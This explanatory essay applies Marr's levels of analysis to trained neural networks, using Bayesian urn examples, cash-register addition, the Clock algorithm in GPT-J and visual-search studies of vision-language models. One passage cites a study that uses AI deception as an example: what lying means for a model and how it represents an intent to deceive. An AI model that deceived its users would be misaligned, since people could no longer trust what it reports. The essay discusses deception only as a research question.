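# Marr's Levels of Analysis for AI Systems, and How an Ideal Bayesian Solution Helps Explain Non-Bayesian Networks

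## What are Marr's three levels, and what is an ideal Bayesian solution?

Marr's levels of analysis are three kinds of explanation for a system that processes information, such as a brain, a calculator or a computer program. One describes the problem the system solves, another describes the procedure and representations it uses to solve it, and the third describes the physical parts that carry out the procedure. The neuroscientist David Marr set out the levels in the first chapter of *Vision* (1982). Cognitive scientists have since used them to tell which theories of the mind compete and which explain different things.

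An ideal Bayesian solution is an explanation at Marr's first level, the computational level. It is the best possible prediction from some data, given explicit assumptions about how the data arose. Psychologists compare people with such ideals to explain why people generalise as they do. In *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, Thomas Griffiths (2024) suggests relating Bayesian models to artificial neural networks in a similar way, with the Bayesian model describing the ideal solution and the network providing a mechanism that might carry it out. This suggestion is least obvious when nothing in the network resembles a Bayesian calculation.

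### The cash register

Marr's example is the cash register at a supermarket checkout. At the computational level, which he called "computational theory", we ask what the goal of the computation is, why that goal is appropriate, and what strategy could achieve it. A cash register performs addition, which maps a pair of numbers to a single number, such as 3 and 4 to 7. Addition has the same properties whether the numbers are written in Arabic, Roman or binary notation.

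Marr used the rules of shopping to explain why the register should add prices instead of, for instance, multiplying them. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and should not change the price of whatever else is in the basket. The total should not depend on the order in which goods reach the cashier, or on whether the customer divides them into two piles and pays for each separately. A customer who buys an item and returns it for a refund should end up having spent nothing. Each expectation matches an algebraic property of addition, and Marr concluded that these properties together define addition.

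Strictly speaking, the four rules don't quite determine addition. An operation that cubes two prices, sums the cubes and takes the cube root also obeys all four, and it would charge about £1.26 for two items at £1 each. The argument works if we add a rule that raising one price by a penny must raise the bill by a penny. The slip doesn't undermine Marr's point, but it shows that a computational-level account is only as good as its constraints, which anyone can check without looking inside the machine.

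The algorithmic level concerns how the system does the computation, meaning what representation it uses for input and output and what algorithm turns one into the other. Most cash registers use decimal digits and the method that children learn at school. To add £2.78 and £1.45, the register starts at the right. 8 and 5 make 13, so it writes 3 and carries 1. Then 7, 4 and the carried 1 make 12, so it writes 2 and carries 1 again. The last column gives 4, so the bill is £4.23. The theory of addition doesn't require this procedure. Roman numerals have no columns to carry between, and even with decimal digits several algorithms will work, some faster and some more tolerant of small errors in the data. The choice of representation also affects which facts are easy to see. Powers of ten are obvious in decimal notation but hard to spot in binary, and the reverse is true of powers of two.

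The implementation level describes how the representation and algorithm are physically realized. A mechanical cash register can hold its digits on toothed wheels, while an electronic one uses wires and transistors. A child adding from right to left on paper may follow the same algorithm as either. Marr's oddest example is a tic-tac-toe machine that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set. It uses a standard algorithm that cannot lose.

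Marr described the three levels as loosely coupled. Hardware favours some algorithms over others. For example, a brain has far more connections per cell than a conventional computer has per logic gate, which suits it to doing many things in parallel. But some phenomena can be explained mainly at one level. The eye's physical machinery explains the afterimage from staring at a light bulb. The Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip back and forth in depth, needs explaining at more than one level. Part of the explanation must be a network of neurons with two stable states, but few people would accept an explanation that left out the drawing's two plausible three-dimensional interpretations.

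### Why Marr put the computational level first

Marr thought that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons was as hopeless as trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers. The structure of feathers and the shapes of wings make sense only once one understands aerodynamics. His biological example was the retina, where certain cells respond to light in small, circularly symmetrical patches. An anatomist can find out how those cells behave by tracing the wiring, but needs some mathematics about filtering images to understand why the patches have that shape.

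His general reason was that the computations behind perception depend more on the problems an animal has to solve than on the hardware that solves them. He also complained that early artificial intelligence researchers too often mistook a program that performed a task for a theory of the task, and then could only find out whether it would handle a new case by running it. The complaint applies just as much to today's neural networks, which have billions of adjustable numbers.

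Still, the computational level is not sufficient by itself. Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio devised two successive algorithms for stereo vision, which matches the left eye's image with the right eye's. Experiments on human perception persuaded them that the brain does not use the first and that the second is roughly correct. Their computational theory stayed the same throughout. So a correct account of the problem can be compatible with more than one algorithm, and other evidence is needed to determine which one the brain uses.

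Readers of Marr often keep the "what" of the computational level and drop the "why". Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) argue in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr’s Three Levels of Analysis* that the "why" is the part that explains most. Their example is a group of neurons in the brainstem that integrates, in the sense of calculus, signals about the velocity of the eyes to produce signals about their position. The neurons compute an integral because the distance an eye travels is the integral of its velocity, so a circuit that did anything else would leave the eyes pointing in the wrong place. Details about the neurons alone could not explain this, because the explanation depends on how the circuit relates to the eyes.

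Cooper and Peebles (2015) point out in *Beyond Single-Level Accounts* that answers to the "why" question usually rely on some background theory, such as evolution, and are harder to pin down than a mathematical function. They recommend treating the "what" and "why" questions separately where possible. The "why" is easy to answer for a cash register because everybody knows what shops are for, but it is less clear what provides the equivalent context for a trained network.

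### Two urns

Many problems that minds and machines face are inductive, meaning that the data do not settle the answer. Bayes' rule gives the ideal solution to these problems, and a small game is enough to show how it works.

A friend secretly tosses a fair coin to choose between two urns. Urn A holds three red balls and one blue, and urn B holds one red and three blue. She draws two balls from the chosen urn, showing you each one and putting it back before the next draw. Both are red. How likely is the third ball to be red?

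A hypothesis is a candidate account of how the data arose, and here there are two, urn A and urn B. The prior is the probability of each hypothesis before the data at hand, which the coin sets at 1/2. The likelihood is the probability of the data if a given hypothesis were true. For urn A it is 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, and for urn B it is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The posterior is the probability of each hypothesis after the data, and Bayes' rule gives it. Writing h for a hypothesis and d for the data,

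P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) ÷ [the sum of P(d | h′) × P(h′) over every hypothesis h′]

where the upright bar means "given". In words: multiply each prior by its likelihood, then divide by the total so that the results sum to 1. The products are 9/32 and 1/32, so the posterior is 0.9 for urn A and 0.1 for urn B.

To answer the friend's question about the next ball, we use the posterior predictive, which averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighting each by its posterior probability. The probability of red is 0.9 × 3/4 + 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.7. A player who assumed the urn was A would say 0.75, which is slightly overconfident. Over many rounds that open with two reds, the third ball is red 70% of the time.

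If the friend instead prefers urn B and picks it nine times in ten, the same two red balls make the urns equally likely, at 0.5 each, and the chance of another red falls to 0.5. Both 0.7 and 0.5 are Bayesian ideals, meaning the best possible predictions given a stated prior and a stated model of how the data arise. The two red balls alone don't determine which is right. As Griffiths notes, the data enter Bayes' rule only through the likelihood, so the prior has to include every other factor that favours one hypothesis over another. Machine-learning researchers use the broader term "inductive bias" for whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits the data equally well.

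The game also shows that the ideal solution barely constrains the method used to reach it. With the fair coin, every red ball multiplies the odds on urn A by three and every blue ball divides them by three, so only the lead of reds over blues matters. A clerk who keeps a tally of that lead and looks it up in a printed table (0.5 for a lead of zero, 0.625 for one, 0.7 for two, and so on) will match the Bayesian ideal exactly, even without knowing about the urns. So the single solution at the computational level can be carried out in at least two ways at the algorithmic level, by the full calculation or by the tally and table.

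### Rational analysis

Psychologists tried Bayes' rule as a model of human judgement long before it became popular. According to Griffiths, researchers in the 1950s and 1960s found that people revise their beliefs in the right direction but more slowly than the rule requires. In 1972 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people deviate from it systematically, for instance by attending to the evidence and neglecting how common each possibility was to begin with. Their findings discouraged psychologists from using the rule this way for more than a decade. In 1987 Roger Shepard used Bayes' rule to derive how any intelligent organism ought to generalise a property from one object to another, rather than to test how well people estimate probabilities. His answer fitted the behaviour of people and other animals.

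John Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, turned this kind of reasoning into a method called rational analysis. He had spent fifteen years modelling the mind's mechanisms, and he credits Marr with changing his mind in a 1988 conference paper, *The Place of Cognitive Architectures in a Rational Analysis*. Rational analysis explains behaviour as the best adaptation to a problem and an environment. The theorist specifies the cognitive system's goals, models the environment it is adapted to, and makes as few assumptions as possible about the resources that computation requires. The theorist then derives the optimal behaviour, compares it with experimental results, and revises the assumptions if the predictions are wrong. Anderson treated optimality as a hypothesis to be tested by its predictions. He did not claim that evolution guarantees it, since evolution plainly fails to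 optimise in many cases.

Anderson's treatment of memory is an example. Like a library that receives a vague request, memory does best to search the candidates in order of how likely each is to be needed, and to stop when the expected loss from missing the next one falls below the expected loss from retrieving it needlessly. If a miss is nine times as bad as a useless retrieval, the search should stop once the next candidate has less than a one in ten chance of being needed. Anderson proposed estimating those chances with a Bayesian calculation from each memory's past use and the cues now present.

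The analysis covers the fan effect, a well-known laboratory result. People who have learned sentences such as "The lawyer is in the park" take longer to recognise one of them when they have studied more facts about the lawyer. Anderson's earlier theory attributed this to a fixed amount of mental activation spreading more thinly over more connections. On the rational analysis, when the lawyer is mentioned, each of *n* known facts has a probability of about 1/*n* of being relevant, so a memory that tracks probability should retrieve each one more slowly as *n* grows. An earlier experiment of his had separated the two factors by testing some facts more often than others, and recognition time followed probability rather than the number of facts. Anderson allowed that spreading activation might still be how the mind tracks the probability, but he thought the explanation lay in the environment.

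Some independent evidence supports the environment assumed in the memory model, which helps answer the objection that a theorist can always invent an environment to fit the data. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science recounts that Anderson and Lael Schooler examined how words recur in *New York Times* headlines, each of which can count as a demand on the reader's memory, and found statistics similar to those the model assumed.

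In *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990), Anderson applied the method to memory, categorisation, causal inference and problem solving. Most of these problems are inductive, and Bayes' rule is the optimal solution to inductive problems, so a theorist who derives optimal behaviour will usually end up with a Bayesian model. Accordingly, in *Is human cognition adaptive?* (1991), Anderson treats people as starting with a weak prior model of the world and refining it with experience. Others extended the method to logical reasoning, language and perception, helped by new statistical techniques that made richer models practical. Cooper and Peebles (2015) wrote that Bayesian approaches had come to dominate computational-level theory over the previous fifteen years, though nothing in Marr's scheme requires this. Marr himself used differential equations, and formal logic or information theory would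 also work.

The change of method also changed what "computational theory" means. For Marr, as Bechtel and Shagrir read him, a computational theory describes the function that a system actually computes, even if in idealised form. A Bayesian model describes the function that the system *should* compute, and its proponents assume that the system comes close. Discussions of neural networks now usually use the second meaning. A computational-level analysis describes what problem a system solves, why, and what an ideal solution would be. How close the system comes to that solution is a separate, empirical question.

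### Terms for neural networks

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units, each of which combines numbers from other units into its own output. Weights are numbers that set how strongly one unit's output affects another, and they stay fixed after training. Activations are the units' outputs for a particular input, so they vary with the input. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Training changes the weights in many small steps to lower the loss.

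Large language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their training begins with next-token prediction, in which the network assigns a probability to every token that might follow a stretch of text. The loss is high when the token that actually followed had a low probability. Post-training comes afterwards and includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

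Nearly all these models are transformers, networks that keep a list of numbers for each token in the input and update those lists through a stack of layers. An attention head brings information to one token's position from other positions, giving some more weight than others. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a block of ordinary units that works on each position separately. The residual stream is the running list of numbers at a position. Attention heads and MLPs add their outputs to it, and later ones take their inputs from it.

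In-context learning happens when a trained model adapts to examples in its input without any change to its weights. For example, a transformer could be trained on many sequences of draws from the urns, with "red" and "blue" as the only tokens and a fair coin choosing the urn for each sequence. After two reds, predicting a 0.7 chance of another red gives the lowest average loss. If a blue comes next, the best prediction for red falls to 0.625. A well-trained network should come close to both figures with its weights fixed, because its activations change as the draws accumulate. The network is non-Bayesian even if its predictions look Bayesian, because nobody built hypotheses, a prior or a step that applies Bayes' rule into it.

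## What do the three levels refer to in a trained neural network?

A neural network is produced by training, unlike a cash register, whose makers can explain its design. Marr's levels therefore apply both to the training process that sets the weights and to the network that exists once the weights are fixed. The answers at each level differ between the two.

Training the transformer on draws from the urns solves the problem of finding weights that give a low average loss, and the training algorithm is a long series of small adjustments to those weights. The finished network solves a different problem, predicting the next ball from the balls so far. Its algorithm might resemble the full Bayesian calculation, the clerk's tally of reds over blues, or neither, and reading all the training code wouldn't reveal which.

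### The levels applied to learning

In *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) applied Marr's levels mainly to the learning process. They hoped a shared framework would help researchers who kept repeating the same arguments about deep learning. Their first example is the Deep Q-Network (DQN), a program that learned to play Atari video games.

At the computational level, DQN's goal is to choose the actions that earn the most reward, which in a game means points. The Bellman equation expresses this goal by setting the value of an action equal to the immediate reward plus the value of the best next action, with later rewards usually counting for less. At the algorithmic level, DQN uses Q-learning. After each move, it shifts its estimate of the action's value towards the reward it received plus its current estimate for the best next action. Other learning algorithms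 use different updates for the same goal. The implementation level covers the network's architecture, the training settings and software such as the replay buffer, which stores past moves for the program to learn from again.

Hamrick and Mohamed use the levels to separate two possible meanings of a common criticism, that DQN doesn't really know what a "ball" or a "paddle" is. This could be a complaint about the computational level, that the goal of maximising points doesn't require knowledge of objects, in which case the remedy would be a different goal. Or it could be a complaint about the implementation level, that this kind of network is bad at representing separate objects, in which case the remedy would be a different network. Someone could accept one complaint and reject the other, so it helps to know which one is meant.

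Neither version shows whether a particular trained DQN has an internal representation of the ball. Davies and Khakzar (2024) make this objection in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*. They accept that Hamrick and Mohamed's analysis is useful for examining design decisions, but say it has no bearing on what the network represents or what algorithm it has learned. They add that, at the algorithmic level, Hamrick and Mohamed consider only algorithms and never representations. That is slightly unfair, since one of Hamrick and Mohamed's examples, a system that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate, includes the question of how to encode the data, although the designers choose that encoding rather than leaving the network to learn it.

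Davies and Khakzar also argue that, without some way of interpreting a trained network, we can apply Marr's levels to it only trivially. We can say that its representations are lists of numbers and that its algorithm is the forward pass, the sequence of arithmetic operations that turns an input into an output. This is true but explains very little, because two transformers with the same architecture go through the same forward pass even if one has learned to add and the other hasn't.

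A more informative account needs both semantic interpretation, which means finding out what properties the activations represent, and algorithmic interpretation, which means finding out what operations the network performs on those representations. One semantic method is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property such as a word's part of speech from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that property. But a sufficiently powerful probe can learn the task by itself, and then its success is more evidence of what the probe can learn than of what the network represents.

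Large language models support the objection. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) point out in *Understanding Large Language Models* that we know the chips these models run on, the matrix multiplications that turn input into output, and the loss that training minimises. This seems to give us an answer at each of Marr's levels, yet researchers still fail to predict many of the models' abilities from the objective, the data and the architecture. Anthropic, which develops Claude, writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that its models learn their own strategies during training and that these "arrive inscrutable to us".

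### The levels applied to a trained language model

In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), Ku, Campbell, Griffiths and colleagues apply the levels to the trained model. They propose studying language models with the methods that cognitive scientists developed for human minds.

At the computational level, an analysis can begin with the training objective, because people wrote it and understand it. The objective is part of the learning process, but here it helps explain the finished model, much as evolutionary pressures help biologists explain an animal. A network trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text. GPT-4 does so even when counting letters or decoding simple ciphers, where likelihood shouldn't matter.

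Another computational-level method is to compare the model with an ideal, such as probability theory, which requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to sum to 1. When researchers asked GPT-4 to judge the probabilities of logically related events, its answers systematically broke such rules in ways that resembled human errors. A Bayesian model can also serve as the ideal, even for a system that only roughly approximates Bayesian inference, because the system's departures from the ideal indicate what has to be explained at the other levels.

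At the algorithmic level, Ku and colleagues recommend inferring representations and processes from behaviour, as psychologists do with people. In one method, researchers ask a language model to rate how similar many pairs of musical notes are, then use a statistical technique to arrange the notes in space so that similar notes lie close together. The result is a helix in which each note lies near its neighbours and near the note an octave above it. Human similarity judgements produce the same shape, although the language models had learned largely from text.

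The implementation level concerns how units and weights realise these representations and processes. Researchers can look for activations that correlate with something of interest, such as the state of a board game, but a correlation doesn't show that the network uses the information. Activation patching tests whether it does. Researchers run the network on one input, save the activations at some location, and insert them while the network processes a different input. If the output changes in the expected way, those activations help cause the output.

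### Inferring representations from visual search

The clearest example of inferring representations from errors is an experiment in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024), which Ku and colleagues discuss. The experiment tested four vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, on visual search, a task in which psychologists ask people to find a target among distractors.

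In disjunctive search, a single feature distinguishes the target, as when people look for a green circle among red circles. They find it just as quickly however many distractors there are. In conjunctive search, the target shares a feature with every distractor, as when people look for a green L among red Ls and green Ts. They take longer as the number of distractors grows, which suggests that they check items one at a time. If they have to answer too quickly to do that, they make more mistakes as distractors are added.

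For each kind of search, Campbell and colleagues made 1,000 images of flat shapes and 1,000 of three-dimensional scenes. Every image had between 4 and 50 distractors, and half the images contained the target, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. They tested GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. All four were perfect at disjunctive search, however crowded the image. In conjunctive search they scored about 90% with five objects, and their accuracy fell substantially as the number of objects rose. Crowding alone can't explain the drop, because it didn't lower accuracy in disjunctive search.

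The researchers use this result to choose between two ways a network might represent coloured shapes. A conjunctive representation has a separate pattern of activation for each combination of colour and shape, so the pattern for a green L shares nothing with the pattern for a red L. A compositional representation reuses one pattern for "green" and another for "L". If the representations are conjunctive, a green L should stand out from red Ls and green Ts as clearly as a green circle stands out from red ones, and accuracy should not drop. If they are compositional, the red Ls and green Ts together activate the patterns for both "green" and "L", so a network that processes all the shapes at once can easily report a green L that isn't there or miss one that is. The models' errors are consistent with compositional representations.

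The errors alone could have other explanations. For example, the models may have found letters harder to tell apart than colours. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, therefore looked inside an open model, Qwen2.5-VL. They showed it one coloured shape at a time and measured how similar its activations were for each pair of shapes. The compositional account predicts moderately similar activations for two shapes that share one feature, while the conjunctive account predicts no more similarity than for any other two different shapes. The measured similarities correlated at 0.93 with the compositional pattern and 0.63 with the conjunctive one. In a search task, the model's attention also went mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target. These results are good support for the behavioural inference, though they come from a different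 model.

Newer models no longer fail in the same way. *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (2025) found the same decline in GPT-4o's conjunctive search, but *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) also tested later models. With 32 items, GPT-4o's accuracy was 50%, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both reached 98%. For GPT-5.5, the difficulty appeared in its reasoning tokens, the text a model generates before it answers. When the target was present, each extra item added about five reasoning tokens in conjunctive search and almost none in disjunctive search. Blurring the letters in crowded images raised the token count only when the blur was extreme, so most of the effort probably went into searching rather than making out small letters.

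GPT-5.5 still doesn't search as people do. People's search times rise about 2.8 times as steeply with the number of items when the target is absent as when it is present, since they must check more of the display before ruling it out. GPT-5.5's token count rose more steeply when the target was present. Claude Opus 4.8 used too few reasoning tokens for us to infer much about how it searched. The problem and its ideal solution were the same for all these models, but an algorithmic account based on GPT-4o would be wrong about GPT-5.5.

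### Where researchers draw the lines differently

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) also apply Marr's levels to trained networks, with more emphasis on methods from neuroscience. For deception, at the computational level, they ask what would count as lying for an AI system and what purpose deception serves in its overall behaviour. At the algorithmic level, they ask how the model represents the true state of the world and an intention to deceive, and how it combines the two to produce an answer. At the implementation level, they ask which layers, units and attention heads carry those representations. They think interpretability researchers have concentrated on the implementation level and neglected the computational level.

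They include more in the computational level than Ku and colleagues do, counting what a system can do and what patterns its behaviour shows as well as the problem it solves. Similarly, *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing whether AI systems are conscious, equates Marr's computational level with the mapping from inputs to outputs. Describing behaviour is useful, but it leaves out the "why" that Bechtel and Shagrir emphasised.

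He and colleagues point out that, from an evolutionary point of view, the brain's only "objective" is to help produce offspring, yet scientists still treat vision and memory as separate problems. A language model's abilities similarly go well beyond its training objective of next-token prediction, so it makes sense to give a computational-level account of each ability. Post-training makes it even harder to name one problem that a model solves.

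The two groups also disagree about where to put sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that redescribes a model's activations as combinations of a few "features" from a large stock, where each feature ideally has one recognisable meaning. He and colleagues place the tool at the algorithmic level, while Ku and colleagues place it at the implementation level. Both choices are reasonable, because the tool can help show what a model represents and where in its activations the representation lies. The level depends on the question being asked, so a tool can be used at more than one level. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) makes a related point about formalisms. Bayes' rule can define the ideal prediction in the urn game, or it can describe the steps someone goes through to reach it.

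#### Is the implementation the weights or the chip?

Marr's implementation level describes how a system is physically realised, whereas weights are numbers that we can copy from one machine to another. This favours Keller and Eisenmann's view that the physical substrate of a language model is computer hardware and its logic gates.

Hamrick and Mohamed give both answers in the same paper. When they analyse DQN as a whole, the network's architecture belongs to the implementation level. When they analyse only the part of DQN that processes images, the architecture belongs to the algorithmic level, and the choice of processor is the implementation. They don't regard this as a contradiction, since the levels can apply to a whole system or to one of its components.

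Ku and colleagues choose weights and units, which seems better for explaining trained models. The same chip can run a network that adds correctly and one that can't add at all, so the difference between them must come from the weights. The chip does explain a few things. Computers round numbers, so doing the same additions in a different order can slightly change the result and occasionally a model's output. Such cases resemble Marr's example of the afterimage.

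#### Do networks blur algorithm and implementation?

Ku and colleagues say that the algorithmic and implementation levels overlap in a neural network. A network's weights both store its procedure and help carry it out, so a discovery about the network often identifies a step in the procedure and the component that performs it at once. With a cash register, by contrast, we can explain how it carries digits without mentioning its wheels.

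Haputhanthri and colleagues provide an example in Molmo, a vision-language model that counts objects by first writing down the coordinates of each one. They found attention heads in the model's nineteenth layer that direct its attention from object to object, and called them search heads. When they replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for an object later in the sequence, Molmo continued from the later object and skipped those in between. The experiment shows that Molmo's algorithm goes through the objects in a fixed order, and that its implementation uses attention patterns to control its progress.

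The distinction is still useful. Haputhanthri and colleagues found similar heads in Qwen2.5-VL, which has different weights. One description of the search procedure might cover both models, while a list of particular heads applies only to one. It may also help to separate the algorithm from the architecture it runs on, as Anderson and the computer scientist Allen Newell proposed for the mind. The forward pass would then count as part of a transformer's architecture, and "algorithm" would mean the procedure the network has learned.

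#### Do the levels leak?

In *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, Angelou (2025) calls Marr's scheme a "leaky abstraction" when applied to language models, a programming term for a simplification that doesn't fully hide the details beneath it. She finds the scheme useful, but argues that researchers usually have to choose where to draw the line between levels and defend that choice.

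The disagreements above show that she is right, although some are easy to resolve. Researchers who disagree about weights and chips can say which system they are analysing, and those who disagree about sparse autoencoders can say which question they are asking. In other cases, the levels are harder to separate. Psychologists who study reading predict how long readers will spend on a word using a measure called surprisal, which is higher the less probable the word is in its context. As *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) points out, researchers take the numbers from particular language models, and when they choose the model that best fits human data they are also choosing an algorithm, even though surprisal sounds like a purely computational-level idea. Marr described the levels as loosely coupled, which allows for some of this overlap but doesn't specify where to draw the lines between them.

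### Addition at all three levels

Marr introduced his levels with the example of a cash register doing addition, and researchers have studied how language models add. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) gave three models all 10,000 problems that add two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent each number as a position on several dials and on a straight line that tracks its size. The dials complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. This representation is called a generalised helix. They propose that the models add by rotating the dials, which they call the Clock algorithm. For example, to add 58 and 67 on the ten-number dial, the model would start at 288 degrees for 58 and rotate by 252 degrees for 67. The total is 540 degrees, or one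 full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the position for numbers ending in 5. The hundred-number dial gives 25 by the same method, and the straight line distinguishes 125 from 25.

They tested the helix with activation patching. They changed the first number in a problem, which made the original answer wrong, then inserted saved activations for the original number. At the most effective layer, this raised the model's score for the original answer by 8.34. An approximation that kept only the helix raised it by 7.21, while one built from powers of the number raised it by 3.09. So the helix captures most of what GPT-J uses to represent a number in addition.

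The evidence that all three models use the Clock algorithm is less direct, and Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the components in detail only in GPT-J. They also cite Nikankin and colleagues (2024), who claim instead that language models do arithmetic with many separate rules of thumb in particular neurons. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified understanding of arithmetic in these models as an open problem. The algorithmic and implementation entries for the trained network below therefore describe the best-developed proposal, which is still unsettled.

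| Level | The process that trained GPT-J | GPT-J after training |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Find weights that predict the next token well across a large body of text. Addition matters because some of that text contains sums. | Given "a + b =", predict the token that comes next. The correct sum is the ideal answer because it is what usually follows in text. |
| Algorithmic | Compare each prediction with the token that actually followed, and adjust every weight slightly to lower the loss. | Represent a and b as helices, combine them into a helix for a + b, and convert that helix into an answer. |
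| Implementation | The transformer architecture, the training settings and the software, running on computer chips. | Attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, move the two helices to the last token. MLPs in layers 14–18 build the helix for the sum, and MLPs in layers 19–27, with a few heads, turn it into an answer. |

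## Why does an ideal solution help explain a network that works differently?

Each sum given to GPT-J has one right answer, so the ideal solution is easy to state. Most problems that engineers give to neural networks are more like the urn game, where the data leave the answer uncertain and the ideal solution is a set of probabilities. Griffiths and his colleagues argue that these probabilities help explain a trained network even if nothing inside it resembles a Bayesian calculation.

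### The argument

To an engineer building a system that makes predictions, Bayesian inference and deep learning are rival methods, and deep learning is now the likelier choice. That choice affects how the system makes its predictions, but it doesn't change what a good prediction is. After two red balls, the best estimate of the chance of a third is 0.7, whether a statistician, a clerk or a transformer makes it.

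Training moves the network towards this ideal because Bayesian predictions have the lowest average loss. So if training succeeds, the network's outputs should be close to the ideal.

The Bayesian model explains why the network's outputs are about 0.7, and a study of the weights and activations would explain how the network produces them. Both explanations can be right, as long as the network's procedure approximates the ideal solution reasonably well.

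Griffiths and his colleagues also have a practical reason for starting with the ideal solution. Large networks are hard to interpret, and companies often keep the weights secret, so outsiders can study many systems only through their behaviour. Psychologists are used to studying people in much the same way.

An ideal solution is most directly useful for predicting behaviour. We could predict the transformer's 0.7 just by knowing that a fair coin chose the urn in every training game, without seeing the transformer's weights or any of its outputs.

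We can also use the ideal to describe a network's inductive bias as a prior. Suppose we don't know how the training games were set up, and the network gives red a probability of 0.5 after two reds. Working backwards through Bayes' rule, we can say that it behaves as if urn B were nine times as likely as urn A before any draws. With that prior, a third red should raise the probability to 0.625. If it does, a single ratio summarises a bias that may be spread over millions of weights. If the probability rises to 0.8 instead, no prior over these two urns can account for it, because even urn A yields red only three times in four.

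Finally, the ideal shows which parts of a network's behaviour need another explanation. The order of the draws doesn't matter in the urn game, so "red, red, blue" and "blue, red, red" should both give 0.625. A network might give 0.55 after the first sequence and 0.68 after the second. Neither number looks odd by itself, but nothing in the problem can explain the difference. We would have to look for the cause in the network's algorithm, which may give recent draws too much weight. Griffiths and his colleagues suggest that some deviations of this kind come from limited computing resources, an idea that psychologists have also applied to people.

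These uses are less convincing if the theorist can pick a new prior for each result. They work best when the training data determine the prior, or when a prior inferred from one set of predictions also fits another set.

### Why the lowest loss belongs to the Bayesian prediction

The claim about training is a mathematical one, and the proof is short. Let x be the context, meaning everything the network has received so far, and let y be a token that might come next. Let p(y | x) be how often y really follows x in the source of the training data, and q(y | x) the probability that the network gives it. If y is what follows, the log loss is −log q(y | x), which is large when the network gave y a low probability. The average loss in context x is therefore

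sum over y of p(y | x) × [−log q(y | x)]

We can split this into two parts by adding and subtracting log p(y | x):

[sum over y of p(y | x) × −log p(y | x)] + [sum over y of p(y | x) × log(p(y | x) ÷ q(y | x))]

The first part is the entropy of the source, which measures how unpredictable the next token is. It doesn't contain q, so training can't reduce it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities and the network's. It is never negative, because the natural logarithm of a number is never greater than the number minus one, and it is zero only if q equals p for every possible next token. The training loss is the average over contexts, weighted by how often each occurs. It is therefore lowest when the network's predictions equal p(y | x) in every context that occurs.

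Bayes' rule comes in because p(y | x) is the posterior predictive. Imagine collecting every training game that opened with two reds. Nine in ten of them used urn A, since 0.9 is the posterior probability of urn A. In those games the next ball is red three times in four, and in the rest it is red one time in four, so red comes next in 70% of the collection. In general,

p(y | x) = sum over h of p(y | h, x) × p(h | x)

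where h is a hypothesis about the source and p(h | x) is its posterior probability. The network never receives a label for the urn, and it doesn't need one. How often each urn appears in the training games determines the prior, and the sequences reflect that prior in what tends to follow what.

Small departures from the ideal probability raise a network's average loss very little, while confident errors raise it much more. In the urn game, the ideal probability of red after two reds is 0.7, and a network that gives this probability has an average loss of 0.881 bits. (A bit is the loss from giving a probability of 0.5 to something that then happens.) The average loss is 0.891 bits for a network that gives 0.75, 1 bit for 0.5, and 1.348 bits for 0.95.

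We can also see the push in individual training steps. After each game, training shifts the network's score for red by an amount proportional to the gap between the prediction and the result. If the network gives 0.75, a red ball shifts the score up by 0.25 units and a blue ball shifts it down by 0.75. Red comes up 70% of the time, so the average shift is 0.7 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 0.75, or −0.05, and the prediction falls. The shifts cancel out on average only at 0.7, the Bayesian answer, even though no step involves Bayes' rule.

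A similar result holds when a network estimates a quantity and the loss is the squared error. Given the data, the average squared error is the quantity's variance plus the squared gap between the network's estimate and the quantity's mean. The best estimate is therefore the posterior mean, which is the quantity's average over all hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

The derivation shows only that a well-trained network predicts how often each token follows each context. As far as the derivation goes, calling those frequencies "Bayesian" seems to add nothing. The Bayesian description becomes useful when we can write down a small set of hypotheses and a prior, and work out from them what the frequencies must be. For example, two urns and a coin are enough to fix the ideal prediction after any of the roughly one million possible sequences of 20 draws. Nobody can do this for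 all human text, so for a language model the ideal usually supports cruder predictions, such as that the model will do better when the right answer is a common string of words.

### What has to go right in training

The derivation identifies the predictions with the lowest loss, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular network will reach them. The network needs enough capacity to represent the ideal predictions, and a very small one might be unable to keep count in a long game. It also needs enough training data, because the proof is about the source of the games, whereas a network that sees only a few hundred games can lower its loss by memorising them. The optimisation has to succeed too, since small downhill steps can stop before they reach the lowest point.

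The remaining condition concerns which contexts occur in training. If no training game lasts more than ten draws, the network's predictions after fifty draws don't affect the loss, so the derivation doesn't determine them. It also barely constrains predictions in rare contexts, because errors there have little effect on the average loss.

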